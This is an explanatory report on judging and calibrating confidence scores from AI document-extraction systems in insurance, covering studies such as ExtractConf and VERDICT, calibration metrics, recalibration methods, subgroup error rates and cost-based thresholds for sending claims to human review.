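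No single signal catches every kind of error, so some developers train a small model to combine several signals. They collect extractions that people have checked, label each one right or wrong, and train the model to predict the label from the signals.

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), by an employee of the financial software company Perfios, describes such a system, ExtractConf. It has GPT-4o read each document twice, with different prompts. The Hunter prompt asks for each field in turn, so the model tends to supply a plausible value even when the field is blank. The Mapper prompt asks the model to scan the whole document and list the values it finds, so it tends to miss inconspicuous ones. A field is doubtful if the two readings return different values, or if Hunter returns a value that Mapper doesn't list. Running either prompt again would not reveal these discrepancies.

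ExtractConf also uses token probabilities, OCR scores, the sharpness of the image around the value, and how far apart on the page the two readings found it. CatBoost, a predictor that combines many small decision trees, turns 40 such signals into one score. Kumar trained it on 1,072 fields from DocILE, a public collection of business invoices, and tested it on another 267. GPT-4o had got about 27% of the fields wrong.

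The last column of the table averages the unreviewed error rate over all possible automation rates, so lower is better.

| Signals | AUROC | Average unreviewed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability, untrained | 0.705 | 14.5% |
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.692 | 14.6% |
| Agreement across five runs, untrained | 0.744 | 13.8% |
| Position, trained | 0.814 | 10.3% |
| Agreement between the two readings, trained | 0.828 | 10.2% |
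| Token probabilities, trained | 0.880 | 7.6% |
| OCR, trained | 0.896 | 7.9% |
| Everything except Mapper, trained | 0.911 | 6.5% |
| Everything, trained | 0.928 | 4.3% |

Kumar says ExtractConf reduces risk by 70% compared with average token probability, but that compares a trained predictor with an untrained score. Training on token probabilities alone raised AUROC from 0.705 to 0.880, so much of the gain came from labelled examples rather than new signals. The second reading does seem worthwhile, since it cut the average error rate from 6.5% to 4.3%. The table doesn't really support Kumar's conclusion that document quality matters more than token probabilities, because the gap in AUROC is small for 267 fields and token probabilities do slightly better in the last column.

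The paper's headline claim is 99.1% accuracy when 80% of fields pass without review. These figures can't both be right. If about 27% of the 267 values were wrong, about 196 were right. An automation rate of 80% would pass 214 values, so at least 18 of them would be wrong and accuracy could not exceed 92%. The abstract gives 99.1% as the accuracy for "the top confidence band" but doesn't give the band's size. One guess is that the band had one error among 106 to 117 fields, which would fit the 99.1% and mean an automation rate of 40% to 44% on this test set.

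Kumar also applied the trained predictor, without retraining it, to 828 fields from CORD, a collection of receipts. AUROC fell to 0.858. The error rate was 4.6% among values that passed a threshold of 0.5, compared with 11.4% among all values. The reported figures imply an automation rate of about 81%. These results are encouraging for a new type of document, but an insurer would need far fewer errors in its critical fields.

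### VERDICT: linking each value to a place on the page

*VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the AI company Quantiphi, describes a system that scores the evidence for a value separately from the value itself. The system works with the insurer's existing extraction software without changing it. A small vision-language model takes that software's output and the page image, and draws a box around the place where each value appears. A trained predictor then estimates the probability that the value is right and the probability that the box is right. A box counts as right if the area it shares with the correct box is at least 40% of the total area the two boxes cover.

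A reviewer can look at the box instead of searching the page, and software can run OCR inside it to check whether the words match the value. The predictor combines this comparison with the model's hidden states, which are the numbers inside the network as it writes the coordinates. Reading hidden states requires an open-weight model, which the user can run on its own computers. Most insurers that extract data through a commercial interface can't read the extraction model's hidden states, so VERDICT uses those of the small model that draws the boxes.

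The table shows AUROC on familiar document types and on two new ones, before and after further training on about 120 labelled fields of the new type.

| Documents | Value | Value, after training | Box | Box, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar business documents | 0.940 | – | 0.867 | – |
| Shareholding notices | 0.605 | 0.799 | 0.641 | 0.905 |
| Foreign-agent registrations | 0.841 | 0.745 | 0.675 | 0.829 |

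On familiar documents, a confidence threshold of 0.90 passed 45% of values, and 94.5% of those were correct, compared with 60% of all values. On shareholding notices, the same threshold passed 34% of values, and 82% of those were correct, only slightly better than the 77% for all values. A small amount of labelling corrected the confidence scores for the boxes but did not reliably correct those for the values, and the value scores got worse on the foreign-agent registrations.

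VERDICT's scores for values were also less reliable when a form had several fields of the same kind, such as two dates. The AUROC for these fields was 0.05 to 0.13 lower than for other fields. Medical invoices often have an invoice date, a date of service and a date of birth.

A simpler alternative is to search the OCR text for the extracted value. On the shareholding notices, which are printed forms, this search found the right place for 69% of fields, compared with 59% for VERDICT's model. But a text search fails when the extraction software has changed the value's format. In one currency column, it found no match for 688 of 1,263 fields.

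### What to ask about "98% confidence"

A vendor may say little about where its score comes from. Box, which sells online document storage, returns a score for each extracted field and suggests accepting values at 0.90 or above, verifying those from 0.70 to 0.89 and reviewing the rest. It warns that a high score is no guarantee and advises customers to track how often high-scoring values are correct. Its documentation doesn't explain how it computes the score. An insurer whose vendor promises "98% confidence" should ask:

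1. What does the 98% refer to? It could be a score for one character, one field or a whole document, or average accuracy on a test set.
2. Which signals go into the score, and which errors can't they detect? If the score comes from repeated runs, the vendor should have tested it on mistakes that the model makes every time. If it relies on a match between two values, the buyer should ask whether the same model read both.
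3. How many values passed the threshold in the test, and how many of those were wrong? The vendor should give both counts for each critical field, on documents like the insurer's own. The buyer can then do the calculation that exposed the ExtractConf claim: accuracy among the values that pass can't exceed the share of all values that are right divided by the automation rate.
4. Can the software show where on the page it found the value?
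5. What happens to the score when the vendor changes the model? Box's scores work with only two named Google models, and a threshold tested on one model may not suit the next.
6. Who keeps the scores? Box neither saves nor logs them, so a customer that wants to audit a decision later has to store them itself.
7. Of the values that scored 0.98, how many were correct?

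## Calibration: whether a score of 0.95 means 95% correct

Calibration is how closely a confidence score matches the share of values with that score that are correct. If a score is calibrated, 95% of the values that score 0.95 are correct, as are 60% of those that score 0.60. An insurer could then estimate its errors before anyone opened a document, because 100 values at 0.95 would contain about five mistakes.

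Suppose an insurer's software reads 1,000 invoice amounts and, to keep the arithmetic simple, gives only three different scores. The mean score is 0.97, which implies 30 errors. Clerks check every amount against its invoice and find 60 errors, twice as many as the scores implied.

| Score | Amounts | Errors implied by the score | Errors found | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 700 | 7 | 14 | 98% |
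| 0.95 | 200 | 10 | 20 | 90% |
| 0.87 | 100 | 13 | 26 | 74% |
| All | 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 94% |

A threshold of 0.95 lets 900 amounts pass without review. Based on the scores, the insurer expects 17 of them (1.9%) to be wrong, but 34 (3.8%) are, so the scores are overconfident. Underconfident scores, which are too low, usually do less harm because they send correct values to a reviewer instead of letting wrong ones through.

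### Measuring the gap

The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, an analyst sorts the values into bins by score, takes the gap between the mean score and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of values, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of that bin that is correct, and confₘ its mean score. If each score in the example has its own bin, the ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.13 = 0.03, so the scores differ from the actual accuracy by three percentage points on average.

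The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the scores are binned. Researchers often use ten bins of equal width, so all scores from 0.90 to 1.00 fall into one bin, which may hold nearly every value an insurer would accept without review. Suppose half of the amounts score 0.98, the other half score 0.92, and 95% of each half are correct. The bin has a mean score of 0.95 and is 95% correct, so the ECE is zero. But an insurer that sets its threshold at 0.98 and expects 2% errors will get 5%. Narrower bins around the threshold would reveal this difference.

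The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between each score sᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct value and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

A correct amount with a score of 0.99 adds only 0.0001 to the sum, while a wrong amount with the same score adds 0.98. Lower is better, and the 1,000 amounts have a Brier score of 0.05322. That number is hard to interpret alone, because it mixes how honest the scores are with how well they separate right from wrong. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split it:

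Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

| Part | Formula | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Σ (nₘ / n) × (confₘ − accₘ)² | Calibration error, so lower is better | 0.00226 |
| Resolution | Σ (nₘ / n) × (accₘ − ȳ)² | How far the bins differ from the average, so higher is better | 0.00544 |
| Uncertainty | ȳ × (1 − ȳ) | How mixed right and wrong values are, whatever the scores | 0.05640 |

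ȳ is the overall share correct, here 0.94. The split is exact if all values in a bin have the same score, and approximate otherwise.

### Why a calibrated score can be useless

Suppose the software gave all 1,000 amounts a score of 0.94. Since 94% are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But their resolution is also zero, so the insurer can only pay all the claims unchecked or review all of them. The miscalibrated scores were more useful because sending the 100 amounts scored 0.87 to a person would have given the insurer a chance to catch 26 of the 60 errors.

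*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) shows that real scores can come close to this extreme. Alves and Vermeersch work at Egen AI, a consulting company that funded the study. They had Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions, and 81% of its answers were correct. They computed several confidence scores for each answer and looked for thresholds at which at least 90%, 95% or 97% of the passing answers would be correct. The last three columns of the table give the automation rate at each target.

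| Source of the score | ECE | Resolution | 90% correct | 95% correct | 97% correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.07 | 0.012 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Same model grading the answer in a second call | 0.07 | 0.029 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Laya, a separate model built to return probabilities | 0.07 | 0.029 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Token probabilities | 0.11 | 0.051 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
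| Predictor trained on the text (random forest) | 0.30 | 0.06 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Predictor trained on the model's hidden state | 0.22 | 0.064 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |

Stated confidence tied for the lowest ECE, but it did not allow any answers to be accepted without review. The model used only eight different numbers for all 10,705 answers, and they clustered near the average accuracy. None of the eight was a threshold at which even 90% of the passing answers were correct. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B, with sixteen times as many parameters, also stated just eight values on a set of film reviews. The top two were 0.95 and 0.98, so an insurer that found 0.95 too lax and 0.98 too strict would have no usable threshold in between.

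Laya's scores covered a wide range and were well calibrated throughout, but they did not isolate a large group of answers that were almost all correct. At the 95% target, the automation rate was 0.2%.

The score that worked best for automation had three times the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence. It came from a linear predictor that Alves and Vermeersch trained on the hidden state at the end of each of nearly 75,000 graded answers. At the 95% target, it passed 62.1% of answers. Of those it held back, 43% were wrong, so reviewers would have spent their time on answers that often needed correction.

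This score was badly calibrated because it was too low, partly because of how the researchers marked the answers. Most training questions had one accepted answer, while test questions often had several, so some answers counted as correct in the test would have been marked wrong in training. When the researchers graded the test against a single answer, the reliability error fell by about half. An insurer would have the same problem if it trained a score on exact character matches and later accepted "12 Mar 2026" for 2026-03-12.

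About 98.5% of the questions come from SQuAD, a public test in which the answer is a phrase in a given passage. This resembles extracting data from insurance documents, but the passages are clean text, with no blurred photos, tables or invoices with two dates. A larger model might also rate the correctness of its own answers more accurately than Gemma 2 did. The mathematical result that a low ECE gives no information about resolution should still carry over.

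### Three ways to repair the scores

If scores rank values well but are too high or too low, an analyst can correct them without changing the model. The three usual methods all use a set of values that people have marked right or wrong to fit a function that converts old scores into new ones.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both adjust the log-odds of a score s, ln(s / (1 − s)). A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and 0.99 has log-odds of about 4.6. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T and converts the result back to a probability. If T is above 1, every score moves towards 0.5. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a number a and adds a number b, so it can also shift all the scores up or down. Isotonic regression doesn't use a fixed formula, but fits a step function that follows the checked data as closely as possible without ever decreasing.

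The best single temperature for the 1,000 amounts is about 1.27. It lowers the scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.87 to 0.97, 0.91 and 0.82. This is an improvement, but 0.82 is still too high for the last group, where 74% are correct. Platt scaling gives 0.98, 0.90 and 0.74, which match the observed shares to two decimal places, and isotonic regression matches them exactly.

If the insurer keeps its threshold at 0.95 after Platt scaling, only the 700 amounts in the top group pass. The error rate among unreviewed amounts falls from 3.8% to 2.0%, and the automation rate falls from 90% to 70%. The insurer could have achieved the same result by raising the threshold on the old scores to 0.99. Platt scaling lets the insurer read a score as the probability that an amount is correct, but it doesn't help identify which 14 of the 700 amounts are wrong.

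Calibration repairs generally preserve the order of the scores. Platt scaling with a positive slope and temperature scaling of a finished score both leave AUROC unchanged. Isotonic regression can create ties by giving two different scores the same new value, but it never puts a lower score above a higher one. The order can shift slightly if an engineer applies the temperature to the model's token probabilities before combining them into a score.

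Alves and Vermeersch found that Platt scaling reduced the ECE of the hidden-state score from 0.22 to 0.006 and that of stated confidence from 0.07 to 0.009. After scaling, every score they tested had an ECE of 0.02 or less, but the Brier score was 0.09 for the hidden-state score and 0.15 for stated confidence. A vendor that advertises a low ECE may therefore have only rescaled a weak score.

Rescaling is least useful when all the scores are nearly the same. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images with an average token-based confidence of 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. Every answer scored at least 0.9, so a threshold at that level would have passed them all. Rescaling could lower the scores to about 0.56 to match the model's accuracy, but they still would not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.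 Kumar reports a similar problem on invoices, where thresholds on average token probability passed everything at any practical level, although about a quarter of the fields were wrong.

#### How much checked data a repair needs

Repairing the scores requires examples of errors, which are scarce. The clerks checked 1,000 amounts and found 60 errors, but only 14 were in the top group, which matters most for automation. If they had happened to find 7 or 21 errors in that group, its repaired score would have been 0.99 or 0.97. Isotonic regression is especially prone to fitting this kind of chance variation because it can fit each part of the range separately. With few errors, a method with one or two adjustable numbers is safer.

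The insurer also needs to use different values for fitting and testing, because any repair or threshold looks good on the data that produced it. When Alves and Vermeersch chose thresholds on nine-tenths of their answers and tested them on the rest, the hidden-state score still met its targets, but one predictor trained on the text did not. With a threshold chosen for 97% accuracy, only 94.2% of the answers that passed were correct, so the error rate was nearly double the target.

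### Calibration differs between models and versions

A correction that calibrates one model's scores can stop working when the vendor switches to another model. The best evidence on documents comes from ConfBench, a public test that *Can You Trust the Confidence?* introduced in August 2026. Most document collections are clean, so models make too few mistakes on them for anyone to check whether values that score 0.60 are correct 60% of the time. The researchers therefore degraded a varied set of documents in 20 controlled ways, which gave them 1,346 versions and more than 70,000 evaluations of individual fields.

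The study tested four commercial and three open models, using both stated confidence and token probabilities. Calibration ranged from near-perfect to severely overconfident across models. Within Anthropic's Claude family, more capable models gave better confidence scores, but parameter count was a poor predictor of calibration across families. Giving a model OCR text together with the page image also made its confidence more accurate. Corrections fitted separately to each model rescaled its scores without changing their ranking, as the mathematics requires.

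Token probabilities worked best as a confidence score when the researchers used only the probability of a value's first token instead of the average across all its tokens. In the earlier example of 184.00, that would give a score of 0.70 instead of 0.89.

The degraded images make it possible to test low scores, but the researchers chose the mix of image defects. A model calibrated on ConfBench can be miscalibrated on the photos one insurer's customers send, which may be degraded less often or in different ways.

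Calibration can get worse because a model gets better. In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes*, Abumelha (2025) trained the open model Mistral Nemo to find clinical facts in notes that medical students wrote for a licensing exam. Over five rounds of training, the extraction score rose from 0.82 to 0.99 out of 1, while the model's average confidence stayed at 0.84. The ECE rose from 0.060 to 0.147 because the model had become underconfident, though the Brier score improved from 0.087 to 0.036.

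An insurer that compared the two versions by ECE would choose the worse extractor. If it chose the better one but kept its old threshold, it would send many correct values to reviewers. The study measured how much the extracted text overlapped with the reference instead of marking values right or wrong, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Alves and Vermeersch. But after any change of model, the remedy for an insurer is to check a new set of values and fit the repair again.

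### A claim of good calibration on 20 synthetic claims

Few studies test confidence scores on insurance files. One that does is *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), funded by the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body. The researchers built a prototype that reads the documents in an injury claim, such as doctors' letters, phone transcripts and adjusters' notes. It extracts 14 variables, including the severity of the injury, the costs so far and the risk of a lawsuit, and returns confidence scores with them.

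Lieberthal and colleagues claim "strong confidence score calibration" in their summary. They report that variables with scores above 0.85 agreed with expert assessment more than 95% of the time, and those with scores between 0.70 and 0.85 agreed about 85% of the time. They conclude that organisations can process high-confidence cases without human intervention.

The evidence is too thin to show that the scores are well calibrated. The test covered 20 synthetic claims, for which a program generated the patients' medical histories and a language model wrote the documents. The researchers warn that language models write in patterns that language models recognise well, and that real records contain abbreviations, OCR errors and ambiguities. The sample is also small. Twenty claims with 14 variables each yield 280 values. If half of them scored above 0.85 and 5% of those were wrong, the finding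 of good calibration would rest on seven errors.

It is also unclear how the agreement rates were calculated. Two pharmacists rated the output for each claim as a whole, from 1 to 5 on ten measures of quality, such as accuracy and reasoning. Confidence scores apply to particular variables, however, and the study gives no table that connects them to the ratings. It also doesn't report an ECE or the number of values in each score range. The pharmacists' ratings differed by two points or more in 38 of 200 cases, and their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was a moderate 0.53. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since experts can reasonably differ about whether an injury is "moderate" or "major", but it makes 95% agreement with "expert assessment" harder to interpret.

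The study also lists comparing confidence scores with actual accuracy as one of the controls an operational system would still need. That is right, because this test can't establish whether the prototype is well calibrated.

### One threshold, different error rates

Even a careful calibration test can mislead if it pools different types of document. Suppose an insurer checks 1,000 amounts that all scored 0.97, and finds that 882 of the 900 from printed invoices are correct, as are 88 of the 100 from handwritten ones. In total 970 are correct, which matches the 97% that the score implies, so the overall ECE is zero. But without human review, 2% of the amounts from printed invoices would be wrong and 12% of those from handwritten ones. Customers whose doctors write by hand would get a wrong amount six times as often.

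Alves and Vermeersch provide a real example that uses questions instead of invoices. On the original questions, a threshold of 0.5 on the hidden-state score gave an unreviewed error rate of about 5%. They then applied the same predictor and threshold to six other public question sets.

| Question set | All answers wrong | Unreviewed error rate | Correct answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelationExtraction (facts stated in a sentence) | 18% | 6% | 94% |
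| TextbookQA (school science) | 38% | 11% | 21% |
| DuoRC (film plots) | 40% | 14% | 50% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 27% | 15% | 75% |
| RACE (school reading tests) | 50% | about 20% | about 50% |
| DROP (counting and comparing) | 50% | 25% | 48% |

The error rate varied by a factor of four. The share of correct answers that passed the threshold also varied, from 94% in one set to only 21% in another (last column). In insurance, customers in the second group would wait for a reviewer far more often, even though the software had read their documents correctly. Choosing a new threshold using the new questions restored 95% accuracy overall, but the automation rate fell to 20.7%, a third of what it had been.

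An insurer should check calibration separately at least for:

- **Field.** Some kinds of information are harder to score than others. In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026), a system that extracts facts from text had, after correction, an average ECE of 0.10 for relations between things, 0.23 for the things themselves and 0.39 for the participants and details of events. A good average over a claim's eight fields could likewise hide poor calibration on the amount.
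- **Document type.** The printed and handwritten invoices above had the same score and very different error rates. Hospital bills, pharmacy receipts and doctors' letters may differ in the same way.
- **Language and country.** Software that takes the dot in 25.000 for a decimal point may do so confidently on every Indonesian receipt. The error is invisible in the average if few customers send such receipts.
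- **Customer group.** Older customers may send more handwritten letters, and recent immigrants more foreign records. Alves and Vermeersch warn that performance can differ by gender or race, but they did not test this.

Abumelha notes that the same extracted word, such as "fever", can be right for one case and wrong for another depending on the medical context, and considers it inappropriate to apply one correction to all cases.

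Checking every combination of field, document type and language quickly becomes impossible. Four critical fields, five document types and six languages make 120 combinations, so 1,000 checked values would leave about eight for each. It makes more sense to check each dimension separately, draw extra cases from small groups, and look at combinations only where something seems wrong. If a group has too few checked values to support its own threshold, the insurer can send all of that group's documents to human reviewers until their corrections supply the missing data.

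Correcting the scores separately for each group makes error rates more equal, but waiting times still differ. In the invoice example, the scores for handwritten amounts would drop from 0.97 to 0.88, below a threshold of 0.95. All 100 customers would then wait for human review, including the 88 whose amounts the software had read correctly. Most of those 88 could skip review only if the score better separated correct readings of handwriting from incorrect ones.

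## Setting the threshold by the cost of being wrong

A calibrated score gives the chance that the software is wrong about a claim. To set the threshold for skipping human review, the insurer also needs to know the cost of an error and the cost of a review. A 4% chance of error matters far more on a life insurance policy than on a nine-dollar pharmacy receipt.

This idea began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) let a machine reject a character instead of guessing, to help it cope with worn type and electrical noise. He gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the design with the lowest expected cost. Under what engineers now call Chow's rule, if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should reject whenever the probability of its best guess is 1 − c or less. *Regression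 with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rejection cost as c(x), which lets it differ from case to case.

### The rule

In its simplest form, Chow's rule treats a rejection as a fixed cost with no further errors. Insurance reviewers do miss errors, so the insurer needs four numbers:

- p, the calibrated probability that the case is right, meaning that it contains no error that could change the decision or the amount
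- L, the loss from an error
- c, the cost of a review
- m, the reviewer miss rate, which is the share of errors that a reviewer lets through

If the insurer acts without a review, its expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it orders a review, it spends c and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p)mL. Acting without review is cheaper when

(1 − p)L < c + (1 − p)mL

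which is the same as (1 − p)(1 − m)L < c. The left side is the value of a review: the chance of an error, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times what it would have cost. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > 1 − c / (L(1 − m))

Suppose a review costs $6 and reviewers miss 30% of errors. These numbers and the others in the worked examples below are made up.

| Loss from an error | Threshold | Chance of error at the threshold |
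|---|---|---|
| $20 | 0.571 | 43 in 100 |
| $200 | 0.957 | 4.3 in 100 |
| $2,000 | 0.9957 | 4.3 in 1,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.9996 | 4.3 in 10,000 |

If an error costs less than about 8.57 dollars, a review never pays for itself, even when the software is certainly wrong.

The threshold falls as reviewers miss more errors, because a review that catches few errors is less worth paying for. With a 200-dollar loss, the threshold would be 0.97 if reviewers caught every error and 0.85 if they missed 80% of them. The lower threshold doesn't mean the automated decisions are more accurate, and the total cost of errors goes up. An insurer whose threshold is low for this reason should try to improve its reviews first.

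### What the rule leaves out

Reviewers can also change a correct value to a wrong one. Lonkar derives a similar rule by assuming that every reviewed field has the same chance of error, r, regardless of how reliable it was before review. Review is then worth its cost when p is below 1 − r − c/L. If r is 1%, the threshold for a $20,000 loss is 0.9897 instead of 0.9996. Under this assumption, reviewing a value that is 99.5% likely to be right lowers that likelihood to 99%.

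The main rule can take account of this too. If reviewers spoil a share s of the correct values they see, a review has an extra expected cost of psL, and the threshold becomes

p > 1 − (c/L + s) / (1 − m + s)

If reviewers wrongly change one correct value in 500, the threshold for a 200-dollar loss falls only from 0.957 to 0.954, but the threshold for a 20,000-dollar loss falls from 0.9996 to 0.9967. The threshold never rises above about 0.9972, however large the loss, because above that confidence reviewers introduce more errors than they correct. An insurer can reduce reviewer errors by having a second person confirm any change to a high-stakes value.

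Delay is another cost of review. If the wait costs the customer and the insurer a combined 4 dollars, c rises from 6 to 10 dollars, and the threshold for a 200-dollar loss falls to 0.929.

The rule also requires an accurate p. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that Chow's rule assumes known probabilities, which are rarely available in real problems. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimates are wrong. These estimation errors matter most at high thresholds. If a value has a score of 0.9996 but the true probability is 0.998, the expected loss on a 20,000-dollar error is 40 dollars rather than 8, far more than the 6 dollars a review would cost.

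Confidence scores mean little for very unusual documents. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini et al., 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where the model can't choose between answers, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in its training data. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 is ambiguous, and a reliable confidence score for it will be low. The first bill from a hospital in a new country is novel, and a model that has learned only which answers go with which documents can't detect this. The gate therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar documents, which should go to a person whatever their score.

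### The outpatient claim

On the invoice for 184 dollars, the insurer is about to pay 107.20. The most it can lose by overpaying is that full amount, if it owes nothing. With the same review cost and miss rate as before, the threshold is 0.920. If the software had read 784 dollars, the payment would be 587.20 and the threshold 0.985. Reading an amount too high therefore raises the threshold, which protects the insurer.

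Setting the threshold by the size of the payment doesn't protect the customer from underpayment. If the invoice is for $784 and the software reads $184, the smaller payment lowers the threshold to 0.920, and the customer receives $480 too little. A threshold based on that $480 loss would be 0.982. Insurers that use payment size therefore check least carefully when they may be paying too little.

The score must also refer to the whole claim rather than to each field separately. If each of the four critical fields is 99% likely to be right and errors are independent, the whole claim is 96% likely to be right, which is above a threshold of 0.920 but below one of 0.985. If each field were 93% likely to be right, all four would pass the 0.920 threshold separately, but the whole claim would be right only 75% of the time.

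### The life insurance application

Suppose the software misses the line about heart disease in the 52-year-old applicant's old hospital letter. The insurer offers him the standard price of $1,200 a year instead of the correct $2,000. If the premium stays fixed for 25 years, the insurer collects $20,000 too little, or about $14,000 in today's money at 3% interest.

An underwriting error can cost this much even when the yearly price difference is modest, because the insurer loses the 800 dollars every year.

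If the loss is 20,000 dollars and a review costs 6 dollars, the threshold is 0.9996. But 6 dollars might pay for someone to check a single highlighted diagnosis, not to read 90 pages. If an underwriter needs an hour and costs 60 dollars, the threshold falls to 0.9957. To meet that threshold on a file that takes 100 steps, each step has to be right about 99.996% of the time, assuming that every step matters and errors are independent. The best system in ExtractBench got 96.6% on short documents. Many errors in a medical file are harmless, so the real requirement is lower, but it is still far above 96.6%. The most expensive error, a missed diagnosis, produces an empty field that may have no confidence score.

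### Whose loss counts

So far L has mostly been the insurer's loss. When the insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears most of it.

Suppose software misreads a diagnosis code and the insurer refuses to pay 2,000 dollars it owes on a hospital bill. One in five customers refused this way complains, and each complaint costs the insurer 100 dollars to handle. A wrong refusal therefore costs the insurer an average of 20 dollars in handling, and the formula gives a threshold of 0.571. If L includes the 2,000 dollars the customer should have received, the threshold is about 0.996.

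Even 0.571 makes the insurer look better than it should, because it leaves out the 2,000 dollars that the insurer keeps whenever a customer doesn't complain. If the insurer counted that money as a gain, its loss would be negative, and checking a refusal would never be worth the money. No insurer would openly defend a policy of never checking refusals, but a team that considers only the company's own costs could calculate that this is the best policy.

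I think it is better to start from the contract when working out the cost of a wrong decision. An economist might object that wrong payments and wrong refusals only move money from one party to another, so society loses only the handling costs, but by that reasoning an insurer could hardly justify checking anything.

L is the amount by which either side falls short of what it should have received, with no credit for the other side's gain. The same test applies to the life insurance application. If the software records the father's heart disease as the applicant's own, the applicant may pay 800 dollars a year too much for 25 years, or 20,000 dollars in total. That loss should count as much as an equal loss to the insurer, although the insurer's accounts will show only its own losses.

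Much depends on who chooses L. Lonkar assigns the job to "business, control, and risk owners", who all work for the company. Roots' *How Confidence Scoring and Thresholds Keep Insurance AI in Check* (2026), an article by a software vendor, calls the threshold a risk-management decision for people who understand claims leakage (paying more than the policy requires), adverse selection and compliance. Leakage and adverse selection are the insurer's problems. Roots also recommends human review where an output might reflect bias, but doesn't include customers' losses among its reasons for choosing a threshold.

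Some losses have no sensible price, such as the harm to a patient who gives up treatment after a wrong refusal. Lonkar advises using severity classes when there is no evidence for a dollar amount. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes an alternative for when errors and reviews are measured in different units. The insurer sets the most harm from errors it will accept per unreviewed case, on any scale, and automates as many cases as that limit allows. For refusals, the law may require human review whatever the confidence score.

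### Repeated errors and very large ones

Suppose the software misreads one clinic's invoice template in the same way on 5,000 claims, and each error costs 50 dollars. The estimated probability p is probably wrong for these claims, because a shared misreading tends to get the same unjustified score each time. The total cost can also exceed 250,000 dollars, because the insurer has to trace the customers, correct the payments and perhaps explain itself to a regulator. If p were right for every claim and the costs simply added up, the shared cause wouldn't change the expected loss or the rule.

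When the software repeats a misreading, a review that catches it once can also prevent the rest. If one error in 100 leads the insurer to a pattern that would have cost 250,000 dollars, the average value of catching an error rises from 50 to 2,550 dollars, and the threshold rises from 0.829 to 0.997. But applying 0.997 to every claim would be an expensive way to find one bad template, and it would fail if the software scored the misreading at 0.999. Checking a random sample of the claims that passed costs less and doesn't depend on the score.

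*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies how a system can learn its own accuracy from expert reviews when it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts without review. If early results make answers at one confidence level look more accurate than they are, the system stops sending those cases to experts and gets no further data to correct the estimate. The paper's algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy until enough expert answers have come in, which means more reviews at the start.

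An insurer may set the threshold too low if its sample of past errors misses rare, very large losses. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost 100 dollars each and the other costs a million. The average loss is about 1,100 dollars, which gives a threshold of 0.992. But an insurer that examined 60 past errors would have only a 6% chance of finding the expensive kind. It would probably estimate L at 100 dollars and set the threshold at 0.914.

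Capping what the software can approve is safer than relying on an estimate of what an error would cost. If the software can't pay more than 1,000 dollars without a person's approval, none of its overpayments can exceed that amount. A life insurer can likewise cap the sum insured that the software can approve. Averages are also a better guide for the insurer than for its customers. An insurer with a million claims can balance a bad error against many good decisions, but those decisions don't help a customer who is waiting for money for an operation.

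### When there are too few reviewers

After a storm, an insurer may have 1,000 claims a day and enough staff to check 100. For this kind of problem, Chow also minimised errors for a fixed rejection rate in 1957, which here is the share of claims sent to review. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this approach when nobody can price a review exactly but processing speed is the bottleneck. Franc and colleagues prove that the solution has the same form as the cost-based rule, which automates the cases with the lowest expected loss and sends the rest to review. The insurer would therefore set the cut-off so that staff check the 100 claims with the highest expected loss.

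Reviewers should check claims in order of average savings per minute, rather than automatically starting with the lowest scores. Suppose one claim has a score of 0.90 and a possible loss of $100, and another has a score of 0.99 and a possible loss of $5,000. If reviewers miss 30% of errors, checking the first saves $7 on average and checking the second saves $35. But if the first takes two minutes to check and the second takes twenty, checking the first saves twice as much per minute.

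In Saketos and colleagues' model, the confidence threshold for acting without review falls as the review queue grows. The threshold is 1 − M/L, where L is the cost of an error and M is the cost of the review plus the extra cost that the case imposes on those behind it in the queue. If an error costs $200, M might be $6 when the queue is empty, which gives a threshold of 0.97. A backlog that raises M to $20 lowers the threshold to 0.90. In a simulation with 50,000 medical questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when the experts could keep up, but was essential when they couldn't. The model assumes that experts never make mistakes.

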